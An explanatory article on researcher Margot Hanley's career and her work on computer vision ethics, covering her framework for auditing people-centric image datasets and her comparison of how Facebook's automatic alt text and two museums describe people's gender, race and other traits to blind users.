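# Margot Hanley: career and research on the ethics of computer vision at Cornell Tech

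## Who is Margot Hanley, and what is known of her career?

Margot Hanley is a researcher and artist who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), especially the data AI systems learn from. She studied for a doctorate in information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. While there, she was first author of two papers on computer vision, software that identifies or describes what an image shows. In 2020, she and four colleagues set out a framework for judging image datasets of people. In 2021, she and a mostly different group compared how Facebook and two museums describe people to blind users. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology who directs Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative, co-wrote both papers. The first author of a February 2026 paper is a Margot Hanley of Duke University, very probably the same person.

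Public sources on her life are few and short: a paragraph from a funder, an entry in a list of grants, a fundraising page and a credit line on a museum's website. Most are undated, so parts of the chronology are inferred.

### Images, labels and alt text

A computer vision system learns from a dataset of images that its developers have gathered. In the method most relevant to Hanley's early work, somebody has labeled each image with a word or name, such as "bicycle". During training, the software predicts a label for each image, compares it with the existing one, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can assign words, or tags, to images from outside the dataset. Each tag comes with a confidence score, and the operator hides tags that score below a chosen threshold. A high threshold means fewer wrong tags but also fewer tags overall.

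People-centric datasets, whose images feature people, are harder to label. Two people rarely disagree about whether something is a bicycle, but the person in a picture may reject the label they are given for an identity category, meaning a social grouping such as race, gender, age or disability. The picture may also lack the information needed to choose the right label.

Alt text is a written description of an online image, stored in the page's code. Many blind and low vision (BLV) people hear it through a screen reader, a program that reads the contents of a screen aloud. Traditionally the person who uploaded the image wrote the description, if anyone did. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), Hanley, Barocas and colleagues describe the resulting alt text as scarce and of poor quality. Facebook tried to address this in 2016 by launching automatic alt text (AAT), a tool that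 uses computer vision to produce the descriptions. Whether a person or a machine writes the alt text, it must also be decided which features are salient, meaning important enough to mention in a given image and setting. The choice matters because listeners can't skip over a detail as easily as sighted people can, and they don't learn about details the description omits.

### From economics to information science

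The fullest account of Hanley's education is the Brown Institute's one-paragraph profile, *Margot Hanley*. It lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Oberlin College, a master's in sociology from Columbia University, and doctoral study in information science at Cornell Tech, but gives no years. It describes her research interests as the social and ethical factors behind "the production of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". Both computer vision papers that followed fit this description, since they deal with choices people make while building a system, well before anyone can measure what it does in use.

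The Brown Institute for Media Innovation, a joint venture of Columbia Journalism School and Stanford's School of Engineering, also funded her. In *Announcing our 2019-20 Magic Grants!*, the institute introduced Hanley as a research assistant at Cornell Tech and a graduate student in sociology at Columbia. She was therefore working at Cornell Tech before she became a doctoral student there, and the undated profile, which calls her a PhD student, must be later than the announcement. It can't be much later, because it mentions her exhibition "Last Meal Receipts" as still on display. A magazine review places those receipts in the museum's 2019 season, and the museum included them in its 2020 catalogue. She most likely began her doctorate in 2019 or 2020.

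Her project, "AI identities", received one of four seed grants, a new, smaller award for prototypes and early development. The institute also made nine full Magic Grants, and put the year's total at $1 million without giving a figure for each project. Hanley shared the grant with Shiri Azenkot, then an assistant professor at Cornell Tech. They wanted to find out who decides how image captions represent people's identities, and what guidelines exist for this. They planned to analyse AI-generated alt text and to interview blind users and computer scientists at technology companies.

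The 2021 paper appears to be the outcome of the project, though the project's name does not appear in it. Hanley and Azenkot are both authors, the subject is the same, and the acknowledgements credit the Brown Institute along with the National Science Foundation (grant CHS-1901151) and the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. But the method had changed. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues worked from public documents, without interviews or a formal audit of Facebook's tool. They presented their comparison of organisations as a complement to an interview study of screen reader users that Cynthia Bennett and colleagues had carried out at about the same time. The Brown Institute did not fund a project of Hanley's in its next round, for 2020–21.

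### Nissenbaum, the Digital Life Initiative and the co-authors

Nissenbaum's best-known idea is contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control over one's own information. Every social setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, has norms about who may share what kind of information about whom, with whom and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to consult a specialist. If the doctor instead sells that information to an employer, the sale violates the patient's privacy because it breaks the norms of the clinic, even though the patient disclosed the illness freely. The theory also applies to photographs that people post for friends and that researchers later collect to train software. Nissenbaum has also written for decades on values in technology, arguing that a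 technical design can favour some interests over others whether or not its makers intended that. In a 1996 article on bias in computer systems, she and Batya Friedman distinguished between bias that a system takes from society, bias that arises from technical constraints, and bias that arises when a system is used in a setting its designers had not foreseen.

The Digital Life Initiative, which Nissenbaum directs, is a research programme at Cornell Tech on the ethics, politics and policy of digital technology. By July 2018 it had a coordinator for its grants and events, according to the CV of Jessie Taft, who held the post. It also has fellows and research affiliates. A Cornell Tech student's *Fellowships & Awards* page lists a doctoral fellowship from the initiative in 2024, and a contributor's note at New Mandala describes Margaret Jack as a research affiliate. Hanley may have held a similar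 title, but no Cornell page confirming one has turned up. Her documented link to the initiative is her work with Nissenbaum. In the 2021 acknowledgements, the authors thank members of a different Cornell group, the Artificial Intelligence, Policy, and Practice initiative.

Besides Hanley and Nissenbaum, the 2021 paper has three authors, each with a different specialty. Azenkot studies technology for people with visual impairments. The paper cites a 2017 study of computer-generated descriptions and photo sharing that she wrote with Shaomei Wu and others. Wu was also the lead author of Facebook's own research paper on its AAT tool. Even so, the 2021 authors state that they had no "insider" knowledge of how Facebook set its policies.

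Karen Levy is an associate professor of information science at Cornell and an associate member of its law faculty. She studies what happens when organisations use digital technology to enforce rules and make decisions about people, particularly where those people are in unequal positions. Much of her research is about work and workers. Solon Barocas, of Microsoft Research and Cornell, works on fairness in machine learning. In a 2017 paper, he, Kate Crawford and two others distinguished between allocative harms, such as denying someone a loan, and representational harms, such as demeaning or stereotyping a group. The harms of a bad image description are mostly representational.

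The 2020 framework had a more technical team, most of whom build vision systems. Noah Snavely, a professor of computer science at Cornell Tech, develops methods for reconstructing places in 3D from ordinary photographs. Hadar Averbuch-Elor works on computer vision and graphics, and Apoorv Khandelwal is a computer scientist.

### Receipts and other art

Hanley's best-documented artwork, "Last Meal Receipts", is unrelated to AI. It consists of fourteen receipts for the last meals of people on death row in Georgia. According to Mmuseumm's exhibition text, *Last Meal Receipts*, a prisoner who does not want the standard last meal of chicken and rice with vegetables can make a special request. Somebody then has to process the order, approve it by email, drive to a restaurant and pay. The receipts show details such as a tip of $0, a cashier's name, or a handwritten note by a prison employee. Each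 prisoner got the meal at about four in the afternoon. The executions followed at seven, except that of Keith Leroy Tharpe, which the Supreme Court stayed at 10:31 that night. He died of cancer in January 2020. The Georgia Department of Corrections supplied scans of the receipts under the state's Open Records Act.

Mmuseumm occupies 36 square feet in a former freight elevator in Tribeca, Manhattan, according to *Big idea, small footprint* (2019), a review in Eye by the design writer Steven Heller. Heller described the receipts as part of a wall of prison-related objects and did not mention Hanley. The museum credits the exhibition as "organized in collaboration with Margot Hanley", which doesn't make clear how much of the idea was hers or whether she asked the prison department for the documents. The Brown Institute's profile of her, however, presents the exhibition as her own recent work,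 an example of art that probes the "obscured realities of institutions, supply chains, and procurement processes".

A donation page on Fractured Atlas, a non-profit organisation through which artists can raise tax-deductible gifts, describes Hanley rather differently. On the page, titled *Margot Hanley's Research-Based Art Practice*, she is an artist who makes interactive pieces to teach the public about technologies such as virtual reality, robotics and AI. She approaches them through familiar themes, including love and religion, to make them less intimidating. The page, which is undated and written in the third person, is the only source that connects her art with her scholarship. According to the page, her art draws on skills from her doctoral research "on the implications of artificial intelligence on human quality of life". That topic is broader than either computer vision paper. The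 phrase may describe the dissertation she had in mind, or it may just be a summary for donors.

The text doesn't explain how one influences the other. The receipts and the 2021 paper are somewhat similar in method, since both examine what an institution's own routine documents reveal about decisions that outsiders seldom see. But this comparison is an interpretation, and Hanley does not make it in either work.

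### After Cornell Tech

It is unclear whether Hanley completed the doctorate. A brief search found no dissertation under her name, and no announcement of the degree has been found, but this is weak evidence either way.

Hanley next appears at Duke University in North Carolina. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists her affiliation as Science and Society, without a job title or any mention of Cornell. The name and subject make it safe to infer that this is the same Margot Hanley, as both earlier papers also concern the ethics of AI and the 2020 one deals specifically with training data. The last of the five authors, Nita Farahany, is a professor of law and philosophy and the founding director of Duke Science & Society, according to Duke University's profile *Nita A. Farahany*.

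The paper extends her work from images to brain recordings. A brain foundation model is a general-purpose AI system trained on large amounts of brain data, such as EEG recordings of electrical activity or fMRI scans. Developers hide a short stretch of a long recording and have the model predict it from what comes before and after. Over tens of thousands of these exercises, the model learns the statistical patterns typical of brain signals, and developers can then adapt it to a particular task with very little extra data. One model, BrainWave, could accurately detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease after only five examples.

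This first stage of training needs no labels, so Hanley, Yeh and colleagues focus less on what to call people, a recurring concern in the computer vision work, and more on where the data comes from. They describe recordings that researchers collected decades ago under the strict rules of clinical studies and that developers now reuse for open-ended purposes, sometimes mixed with data from commercial devices. They group the resulting problems under privacy, consent, bias, benefit sharing and governance. They doubt that ownership and copyright, the usual terms of debate about language models' training data, suit material from a patient's body, and they suggest stewardship, dignity and collective governance as better starting points. They propose some baseline safeguards for the meantime but do not claim to have settled the larger questions. Nissenbaum is not a co-author, but the central complaint,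 that data has moved out of the setting whose rules once protected it, is very close to contextual integrity.

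## How did she and her co-authors propose to judge image datasets of people?

In 2019 the makers of several well-known image datasets of people withdrew them after critics showed how the pictures had been collected and who was using them. Hanley and her four co-authors responded with *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). They took the criticism seriously but argued that open academic research still needed large public datasets, and that some uses were clearly beneficial, such as software that describes images for accessibility or measures who appears in films and on television. They wanted to know how to make datasets that would last.

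Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues proposed a framework that highlights the points in the making of a dataset where ethical problems tend to start. They presented it in a five-to-seven-minute lightning talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The written version is also brief.

### From fourteen datasets to four components

The authors reviewed many people-centric datasets and selected 14 that were either widely used or had drawn prominent public criticism. The makers of 11 had since taken them down. The authors then read academic papers and press coverage and built their categories from the criticisms they found. They stopped when further reading added no new themes.

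They identified nine types of ethical issue: fairness, privacy, subject autonomy (people's say over how their own image is used), safety and security, property rights, representational harm, offense, transparency, and accountability. They do not regard the list as complete. They also asked where in a dataset each issue arises, and distinguished four components.

| Component | What it covers | Issues the authors found there |
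|---|---|---|
| Creation | Finding, assembling and cleaning the images, and assigning labels | Privacy, property rights, offensive content, subject autonomy |
| Composition | The images and labels themselves, how they match up, and which groups of people they represent | Unfairness, representational harm, offense |
| Distribution | How other people obtain the dataset, with its terms of use and disclaimers | Accountability, subject autonomy |
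| Purpose | What the dataset is for | An immoral purpose, or a poor fit between the purpose and the other components |

The authors chose some datasets because people had criticized them, so the 11 withdrawals don't measure how often such datasets fail. The sample is better suited to finding kinds of failure. The authors' sorting is hard to check because they don't list all 14 datasets.

### What went wrong in the withdrawn datasets

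Dataset creators can photograph people themselves or take existing pictures from the internet, and Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues give examples of privacy violations by both routes. Duke MTMC, made in 2014 for research on tracking people across several cameras, contained footage of students on the Duke University campus. Brainwash, from the same year, came from a webcam in a San Francisco café of that name. Neither dataset's creators had notified the people they filmed or obtained their consent. Duke's researchers later acknowledged that they had departed from the plan approved by their university's ethics board by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. The creators of another campus dataset, UnConstrained College Students, advertised that their subjects did not know about the long-range camera, because unposed pictures are more realistic. Hanley and her colleagues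 add that people who consent to appear in a dataset have not consented to every use of it, so creators should tell them what it is for.

Their main example for composition is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that researchers have used to develop many modern vision systems. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English nouns, searched the web for pictures of each one, and paid online workers to confirm the matches. This works for categories such as Burmese cats, but WordNet also contains insults, and the procedure attached them to photographs of real people. The artist-researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen demonstrated this with "ImageNet Roulette", a website where people could upload a picture of themselves and see how a system trained on ImageNet labeled them. The labels included "rape suspect" and "alcoholic".

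Hanley and her co-authors also cite *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), in which Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including ImageNet's own team, found 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. Twelve graduate students flagged both slurs and "sensitive" categories, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, which might offend if somebody applied them wrongly. An inoffensive label, such as "philanthropist", may still be a bad one if a picture cannot show whether it applies. Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories were visual, meaning that a picture could show this. Much of the research on ImageNet had avoided the problem by using a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

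80 Million Tiny Images, another dataset built on WordNet, inherited the same kind of labels. Its pictures were only 32 pixels square, too small to check by eye. MIT took it down after an audit that Abeba Birhane describes in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Birhane says the audit also inspired ImageNet's curators to blur faces and other researchers to build PASS, a dataset with no people in it.

The distribution cases concern what happens after release. Creative Commons licenses prohibited commercial use of 69% of the images in the face dataset MegaFace, yet companies obtained the dataset and no one could readily stop them from using it commercially. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of supposed celebrities that Microsoft withdrew in 2019, could still be downloaded elsewhere. The authors therefore recommend that creators of sensitive datasets consider each access request individually and refuse those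 that don't match the dataset's purpose. They leave open whether a disclaimer on a website is ever enough.

Later evidence supports their doubts about withdrawal. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analyzed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three face and person recognition datasets. In a sample of only about a fifth of the papers citing Duke MTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, they found 73 uses of the first and 54 of the second in work published in 2020, the year after both datasets were withdrawn. Much of this use was through derivatives, meaning altered copies, newly labeled versions, or models already trained on the images. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that 135 papers used Duke MTMC or datasets derived from it, and at least 116 of them used the derived ones.

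### Why purpose has to be checked against everything else

A purpose can be wrong in itself, as with Hanley and her co-authors' example of a face dataset made for telling gay people apart from others. More often, they argue, the purpose and the dataset are each acceptable but don't suit each other, which is what they mean by calling purpose "relational". A face dataset with few pictures of a minority group may work well enough for generating artificial faces, but a recognition system trained on it may make more mistakes about members of that group. Similarly, letting anyone download a dataset is harder to justify when the likely users include people who want to put a particular group under surveillance.

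The authors therefore tell users of the framework to get a clear idea of the purpose, then go through creation, composition and distribution systematically with that purpose in mind. This implies, although they do not say so, that nobody can certify a dataset as ethical in general, only for a particular use. The reasoning is close to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which the paper does not cite.

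### MS-Celeb-1M, taken through all four components

Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues never take a single dataset through the whole framework. They discuss MS-Celeb-1M under creation and distribution. The purpose and composition steps here, and the checks of each component against the purpose, apply their method but are not in the paper.

The dataset was meant to provide a benchmark for large-scale face recognition, and its license allowed only non-commercial research. That purpose is not obviously immoral, so the question is whether the other components fit it.

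The paper itself covers how the dataset was created. The creators listed one million notable people, selected 100,000 of them and collected their pictures through search engines, apparently assuming that public figures give up some privacy. But their idea of a celebrity was so broad that the dataset included private persons, among them journalists and privacy advocates. This looks worse given the dataset's purpose. A recognition dataset connects a face with an identity, so software can learn to pick that person out of other pictures. The same photograph would expose the person much less in a dataset for detecting whether an image contains a face.

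Composition is harder to judge. Somebody looking for offensive labels, like those in ImageNet, might well see nothing wrong with a person's name, but in face recognition the name creates the privacy risk. Accuracy matters too, and Peng and colleagues describe the original collection as noisy. They found five derivatives whose makers had cleaned it, often removing many images, and they ask whether cleaning removes more pictures of some demographic groups than of others. If it did, systems trained on the cleaned version could be less accurate for those groups.

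On distribution, the paper reports that copies and derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M remained online after Microsoft withdrew it. Judged by its purpose, the dataset had failed earlier, because its license never reliably kept the data within non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories of models trained on the dataset, and 18 had licenses that allowed commercial use. Microsoft made matters less clear when it removed the dataset. It told the press that "the research challenge is over" but didn't ask anyone to stop using the copies, and the official copy of the license disappeared with the website.

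The worst of it shows up only in combination: private people, identifiable by name, in a dataset that anyone could copy.

### How it differs from Datasheets for Datasets

Hanley and her co-authors present their work as building on *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). That paper borrowed an idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses, and proposed that every dataset should have one too. It includes more than fifty questions for creators to read before collecting any data and to answer as the work proceeds. The questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

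The highlighter and the datasheet overlap heavily. Both cover composition and distribution, while the highlighter's creation category combines the datasheet's collection and labeling, and its purpose category combines motivation and uses. The datasheet also includes one question about whether anything in a dataset's composition or collection might affect future uses, and the highlighter is organized around that relational idea.

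They differ more clearly in how they handle ethics. Gebru and colleagues originally had a section on legal and ethical considerations, but they deleted it after testing it with product teams at two large technology companies, who tended to avoid its questions. They moved its contents into the other groups of questions, mostly as factual questions, such as whether the people in the data had consented. A creator can answer all of these honestly without noticing that an answer describes a wrong. Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues name the wrongs and connect them to particular decisions, but they supply no questions to work through, so a team could sensibly use both.

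The highlighter has no component for maintenance, although the authors call for it in their conclusion. Leaving it out seems a mistake, given their own cases. One of the datasheet's maintenance questions is how creators will tell users that a version is obsolete, and the failure to tell users this is what went wrong with MS-Celeb-1M.

### What became of the promised guidance

Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues promised a fuller version of the paper and, later, a practical method for finding and reducing ethical hazards. Neither seems to have appeared, so the framework remains a sketch. Its four components and nine issues make 36 possible combinations, of which they explain three at any length: privacy in creation, offense in composition and accountability in distribution. They don't attach safety and security to any component. They give no advice for cases where two issues conflict, as when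 making a dataset fairer means collecting more pictures of people who would rather be left alone. They also don't report testing the framework on a new dataset.

Others later did some of this work, though creators did not feel the benefit quickly. Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators in 2022 for *Building Better Datasets* (2024), and one said "there's no real guidelines" for the problems they all faced.

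The most direct successor, from Sony AI, is *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023). Andrews, Zhao and colleagues cite the highlighter when they recommend a purpose statement, which sets out why creators want the data, what it should contain, who may use it and for what. They want creators to write it before collecting any images, because a team that writes it afterwards can adjust its stated purpose to fit what it collected. They also suggest having outside reviewers examine the statement, and their checklist asks open-ended questions about purpose, consent and privacy, and diversity. Andrews and colleagues also correct a common misunderstanding by explaining that a Creative Commons license deals with the copyright in a photograph and does not show that the person pictured agreed to anything. Even perfect compliance with MegaFace's licenses would therefore not have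 settled the question of consent.

A purpose statement cannot anticipate every later use of a dataset, though. Peng and colleagues give the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person. In 2010 the best reported accuracy was 84.5%, too low for most practical purposes. It later reached 99.9%, and companies began to use the benchmark to advertise their products. Three of the 38 results listed on the dataset's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Peng and colleagues conclude that creators, users and conference organizers should share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) likewise recommends asking critical questions at every stage, and warns users that putting old data to a new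 use may create consent problems.

Sony AI has since tried to put such principles into practice. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced FHIBE, a public dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All participants gave consent and can withdraw later without losing their payment. If they do, the team promises to replace their images as far as possible. Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess them from the images, and the team painted over bystanders. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) answer Gebru and colleagues' datasheet questions for FHIBE. They state that users may use the images only to evaluate AI systems or to train methods for detecting and reducing bias.

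FHIBE shows that a consent-based dataset is possible but expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. They kept only about a third, so the cost was roughly $30 per published image, or about $74 including the $450,000 they spent on legal services, quality checks and a data platform. Consent also does not remove every difficulty. About 72% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage. This is generous, but Andrews and colleagues had already warned that money can act as an inducement for people in economic need.

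FHIBE also meets only part of the need that Hanley and her co-authors started from. It includes about a fiftieth as many people as MS-Celeb-1M, and its terms prohibit general training. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need ways to collect images ethically at the scale training requires.

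## What did their study find about how Facebook and museums describe people?

In 2020, Hanley and her co-authors had named software that describes images for accessibility as a clearly beneficial use for datasets of people. The following year, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues presented a study at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, which found that this use involves a conflict of its own. Blind and low-vision people want to know who is in a picture. Earlier research the study cites found that on social networks they want to hear about gender, race and physical appearance, although their preferences vary with the setting. But computer vision makes more mistakes about people of color and non-binary people, tends to reduce gender to two fixed values, and sometimes produces descriptions that demean the person in the picture. A company that leaves these details out gives blind users less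 information than sighted users get, but if it includes them, it will misdescribe some people and may insult them.

### Comparing written policies

Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's answer to this problem with those of two museums, the Cooper Hewitt (the Smithsonian's design museum in New York City) and the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago. Both museums had published guidelines for describing images. Facebook had not, so the researchers pieced together its policies from public statements. They searched Google News and Factiva, a news database, for articles mentioning Facebook and either "automated alt text" or "automated alternative text", as well as Facebook's own website and blog posts. They read all 539 results, most of which repeated one another. The most detailed source was *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), a research paper by Facebook's own team (Wu, Wieland and colleagues).

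The study therefore compares stated policies, not what AAT produced or whether museum staff followed the guidelines. The authors mainly wanted to study the reasons organizations give for their choices, and public documents are a reasonable source for those. But when the paper reports that Facebook omits gender, for example, it relies on Facebook's own account.

### How Facebook chose its tags

A photograph contains more than any description can mention, so Facebook had to draw up a list of things worth tagging. Thirty annotators looked through 200,000 randomly selected public photos and chose between three and ten prominent concepts in each. Facebook's researchers took the 200 most frequent concepts as candidates, then removed 103 and kept 97. The removed concepts included words for gender, adjectives such as "young" and "happy" that depend on context, and concepts that are hard for an algorithm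 to learn, such as "landmark".

AAT also had a confidence threshold, which according to Hanley and colleagues was about 80% for most concepts and as high as 98% for a few sensitive ones. The engineers who announced the tool in Facebook's *Under the hood* (2016) instead gave a minimum precision of 0.8 and a maximum of 0.99. Precision is the share of a system's tags that are right. Engineers can raise it by raising the confidence threshold, so the two accounts are compatible, but precision is easier to interpret. At 0.8, as many as one in five of the photos AAT tagged "boat" might have no boat in them.

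The tool then put the surviving tags in a fixed order, starting with the number of people and whether they were smiling, followed by objects and then the setting. A typical result was "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor". Facebook could find at least one concept in more than half of the photos on the site, but many others got no description.

In January 2021 Facebook expanded its list from 100 concepts to over 1,200, according to its announcement (Facebook, 2021). Hanley and colleagues wrongly give the original number as 200. They probably took that figure from the list of candidates, since by their own account only 97 of those were kept. They also write that Facebook trained the new model to perform consistently across skin tone, age and gender, but in the announcement Facebook says only that it evaluated its concepts along those lines, and it gives no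 results. Neither slip affects the comparison, which depends on the kinds of words Facebook excluded. The company did not say whether those had changed.

Facebook also trained the new model differently, using billions of public Instagram pictures with their hashtags as labels instead of images that people had labeled for training. Few of the people who posted the pictures can have expected this. The 2020 framework was meant to highlight this kind of reuse, but the 2021 paper does not discuss it.

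### "Ten people, car"

Journalists mostly praised AAT when it came out, but BLV users' reactions were mixed, largely because the descriptions contained so little. Chancey Fleet, an accessibility scholar and advocate, called it "famously useless in the blind community". Many sighted people first came across AAT on July 3, 2019, when a fault stopped Facebook from showing pictures and left white boxes containing the alt text. Some complained on Twitter about how vague the descriptions were. The artist Lior Zalmanson had made the same point in a 2017 exhibit by running famous historical photographs through the tool. It produced "Ten people, car" for the picture of President Kennedy being driven through Dallas just before his assassination.

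Facebook had better results from its own trial. *Automatic Alt-text* describes a two-week experiment that randomly divided about 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, into a test group and a control group. The test group said that photos were easier to interpret and more engaging, and that Facebook was more useful in general. This doesn't contradict Fleet, because the control group presumably had no automatic descriptions, and a few tags can be better than nothing but still a poor substitute for the picture.

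The descriptions were sparse partly for technical reasons. Software that wrote whole sentences was not yet accurate enough for Facebook, and its developers had designed it around what sighted people wanted to know. Hanley and colleagues distinguish these limits from policy, because a company with much better software would still have to decide what to mention. Both technical limits and policy affected the description of the Kennedy photograph. Gender tags would have added a little, but a listener would still not have known who was in the car or why people remember the picture.

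### What the museums tell their writers

The MCA began describing its images after staff realized how much its picture-heavy website excluded people with impaired vision. According to Majumdar (2016) on that website, the museum built an open-source toolkit called Coyote and hoped to describe every image on the site. The Cooper Hewitt asks for both alt text of about fifteen words and a long description that can run to several paragraphs. Its general rule, stated in *On Striving for Digital Inclusion*, is that anything a sighted person can see should be shared with people who cannot see it.

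The three organizations' stated policies, as Hanley and colleagues found them, were these:

| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and skin tone | Race possible, at a very high confidence threshold; no statement on skin tone | Describe visible skin tone; add ethnicity where known and verified | Describe visible skin tone; use racial terms where "obvious and known" |
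| Gender | Never | Where clearly performed and/or verifiable | Where needed to understand the image, and both evident and verifiable |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | Yes, from "baby" to "older person" | Yes, from "baby" to "older person" |
| Disability | No statement | Describe physical disabilities | No guidance |
| Physical features | Some, including beards, eyeglasses and jewelry | Any that are immediately noticeable | Hair color, in a list still to be written |
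| Naming people | Only users who have opted in to face recognition | Recognizable people, with a physical description too | Recognizable figures |

Facebook's entry on race is the weakest. It rests on a 2016 news article by Casey Newton, who reported that the company would require much higher confidence in sensitive cases, including those involving race. Facebook's research paper doesn't mention race, and the study contains no example of AAT tagging anyone's race. The entry on naming was soon out of date, because Facebook announced in November 2021 that it was shutting down its face recognition system.

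The clearest disagreement is over gender. Facebook ruled out "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", while both museums allow such words under certain conditions. The Cooper Hewitt uses "man" and "woman" to describe a 1967 drawing of a car, in which a blond man talks to a woman in a red bikini, because the artist made gender obvious and part of the subject. It calls two visitors photographed playing with levers in an exhibit "people", although one wears a halter top and the other has long hair, because it doesn't know how they identify. The museum is less careful elsewhere in its guidelines, where it calls a saxophonist "a man" with no sign that anyone checked how the musician identifies.

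The contrast with Facebook on skin tone is smaller than the paper suggests. Hanley and colleagues say that nearly all the alt text in the Cooper Hewitt's examples mentions skin tone, but they were counting long descriptions as alt text. The long descriptions often do mention it, but only one of the short texts in the museum's guidelines does, for a portrait of Michelle Obama. For example, the long description of a saxophonist mentions his "medium-dark" skin, while the short one describes only a man playing a tenor saxophone. Screen readers read the short version by default, so a visitor who doesn't ask for more will usually hear nothing about skin tone.

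The two museums are also a narrow sample. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant, advised both and was one of the two main writers of the Cooper Hewitt's guidelines. The museums' agreement on points such as describing skin tone before race may reflect his influence more than a consensus among museums.

### Fear of errors and fear of omissions

Facebook's team worried most about wrong tags. The head of the project told Newton that "in some cases, no data is better than bad data". The team gave the example of software labeling a person a horse, and referred to a 2015 incident in which Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas. Such a mistake is bad for the person in the picture, and it is a particular risk in alt text because listeners can't check the photo and might repeat the error in a comment to a friend.

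They gave a different reason for leaving out gender, saying it is too personal and too dependent on culture to be judged from a photo. No confidence threshold would solve that problem. Facebook does not seem to have applied the same reasoning to race, which it apparently treated as something the software could identify correctly if the confidence threshold were high enough.

The team also considered asking the people who post photos to approve each description. This would have reduced mistakes but created a lot of work, much of it for pictures that no AAT user would ever open. It might also have left blind users feeling indebted to their friends.

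The museums also consider it harmful to leave out information about people. The Cooper Hewitt warns that a writer's instinct for political correctness can remove information. Bahram makes the same argument about wheelchairs. He thinks that avoiding the subject because it is difficult leads to "implicit censorship", though he isn't necessarily interested in identifying a disability, and the wheelchair may not matter in some contexts. He would describe what a writer can see, such as skin color, but not what a writer has to infer, such as ethnicity.

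Matt King, an accessibility specialist at Facebook, had a similar complaint. He was frustrated that AAT could not tell him a photo showed Donald Trump when everyone else could see that it did.

### Why automation and purpose don't explain everything

An obvious explanation for these differences is that people write the museums' descriptions and software generates Facebook's. People can consider context, look up how somebody describes themselves, or decide to say nothing. They also know without being told that mislabeling a person as an animal is worse than mislabeling an apple as a pear.

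Hanley and colleagues accept all this but don't think it is enough. People can object to being assigned a gender by a curator as much as by software, and the screen reader users interviewed by Bennett, Bigham and colleagues (2021) had many of the same concerns about descriptions written by hand. Software can also indicate uncertainty. Facebook tried attaching a confidence level to every tag and dropped the idea only because users found it cumbersome, settling for "Image may contain" at the start. Facebook's staff also chose which words the software could not use, including "woman".

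The other explanation is that social networks and museums serve different purposes. On Facebook, the person in the photo, the person who posted it and the person listening to the description may all know one another, and each has an identity to manage. Museum visitors mostly come to learn about works that experts have chosen. Interpreting those works is part of a museum's purpose, whereas Facebook may prefer to look like a neutral channel.

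Facebook and the MCA also differ in scale. According to the paper, users upload 350 million images to Facebook each day, while the MCA's collection has 2,500 pieces. In less than a second, Facebook receives as many images as the MCA has pieces, and it has to describe them immediately. That is a good reason to automate, and probably also to be cautious about describing identity.

Hanley and her coauthors maintain that some of the differences still remain, and they attribute these to uncertainty about accuracy, the categories themselves and salience. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, because Facebook and the museums differ in both method and purpose, and a comparison of three organizations can't separate the effects of the two. The two museums also differ from each other, although both are art and design museums with human writers and the same consultant. The MCA requires gender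 to be both evident and verifiable, while the Cooper Hewitt's "and/or" lets a writer go by appearance alone. The Cooper Hewitt has a rule on disability, and the MCA has none. Technology companies disagree with one another even more than the museums do.

### What Google, Amazon and Facebook do now

Google stopped returning labels such as "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision, its image recognition service for software developers, on February 19, 2020. The service now labels people with terms such as "person". Google said in its *Vision release notes* that it made the change because a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance. The notes run to December 2024 and contain no reversal, so the policy appears to stand.

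Amazon took the opposite course with Rekognition, a similar service. *FaceDetail*, a current reference page from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, lists a predicted gender and an estimated age range among the details the software can return for each face, but nothing for race or skin tone. The gender prediction is always male or female. AWS warns developers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity, noting that the software might classify a male actor as female if he wears a long wig and earrings for a role. It recommends the feature mainly for statistics about groups. The sample labels in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* include "Bride", so gendered words can come from the general labeling tool as well as from face analysis.

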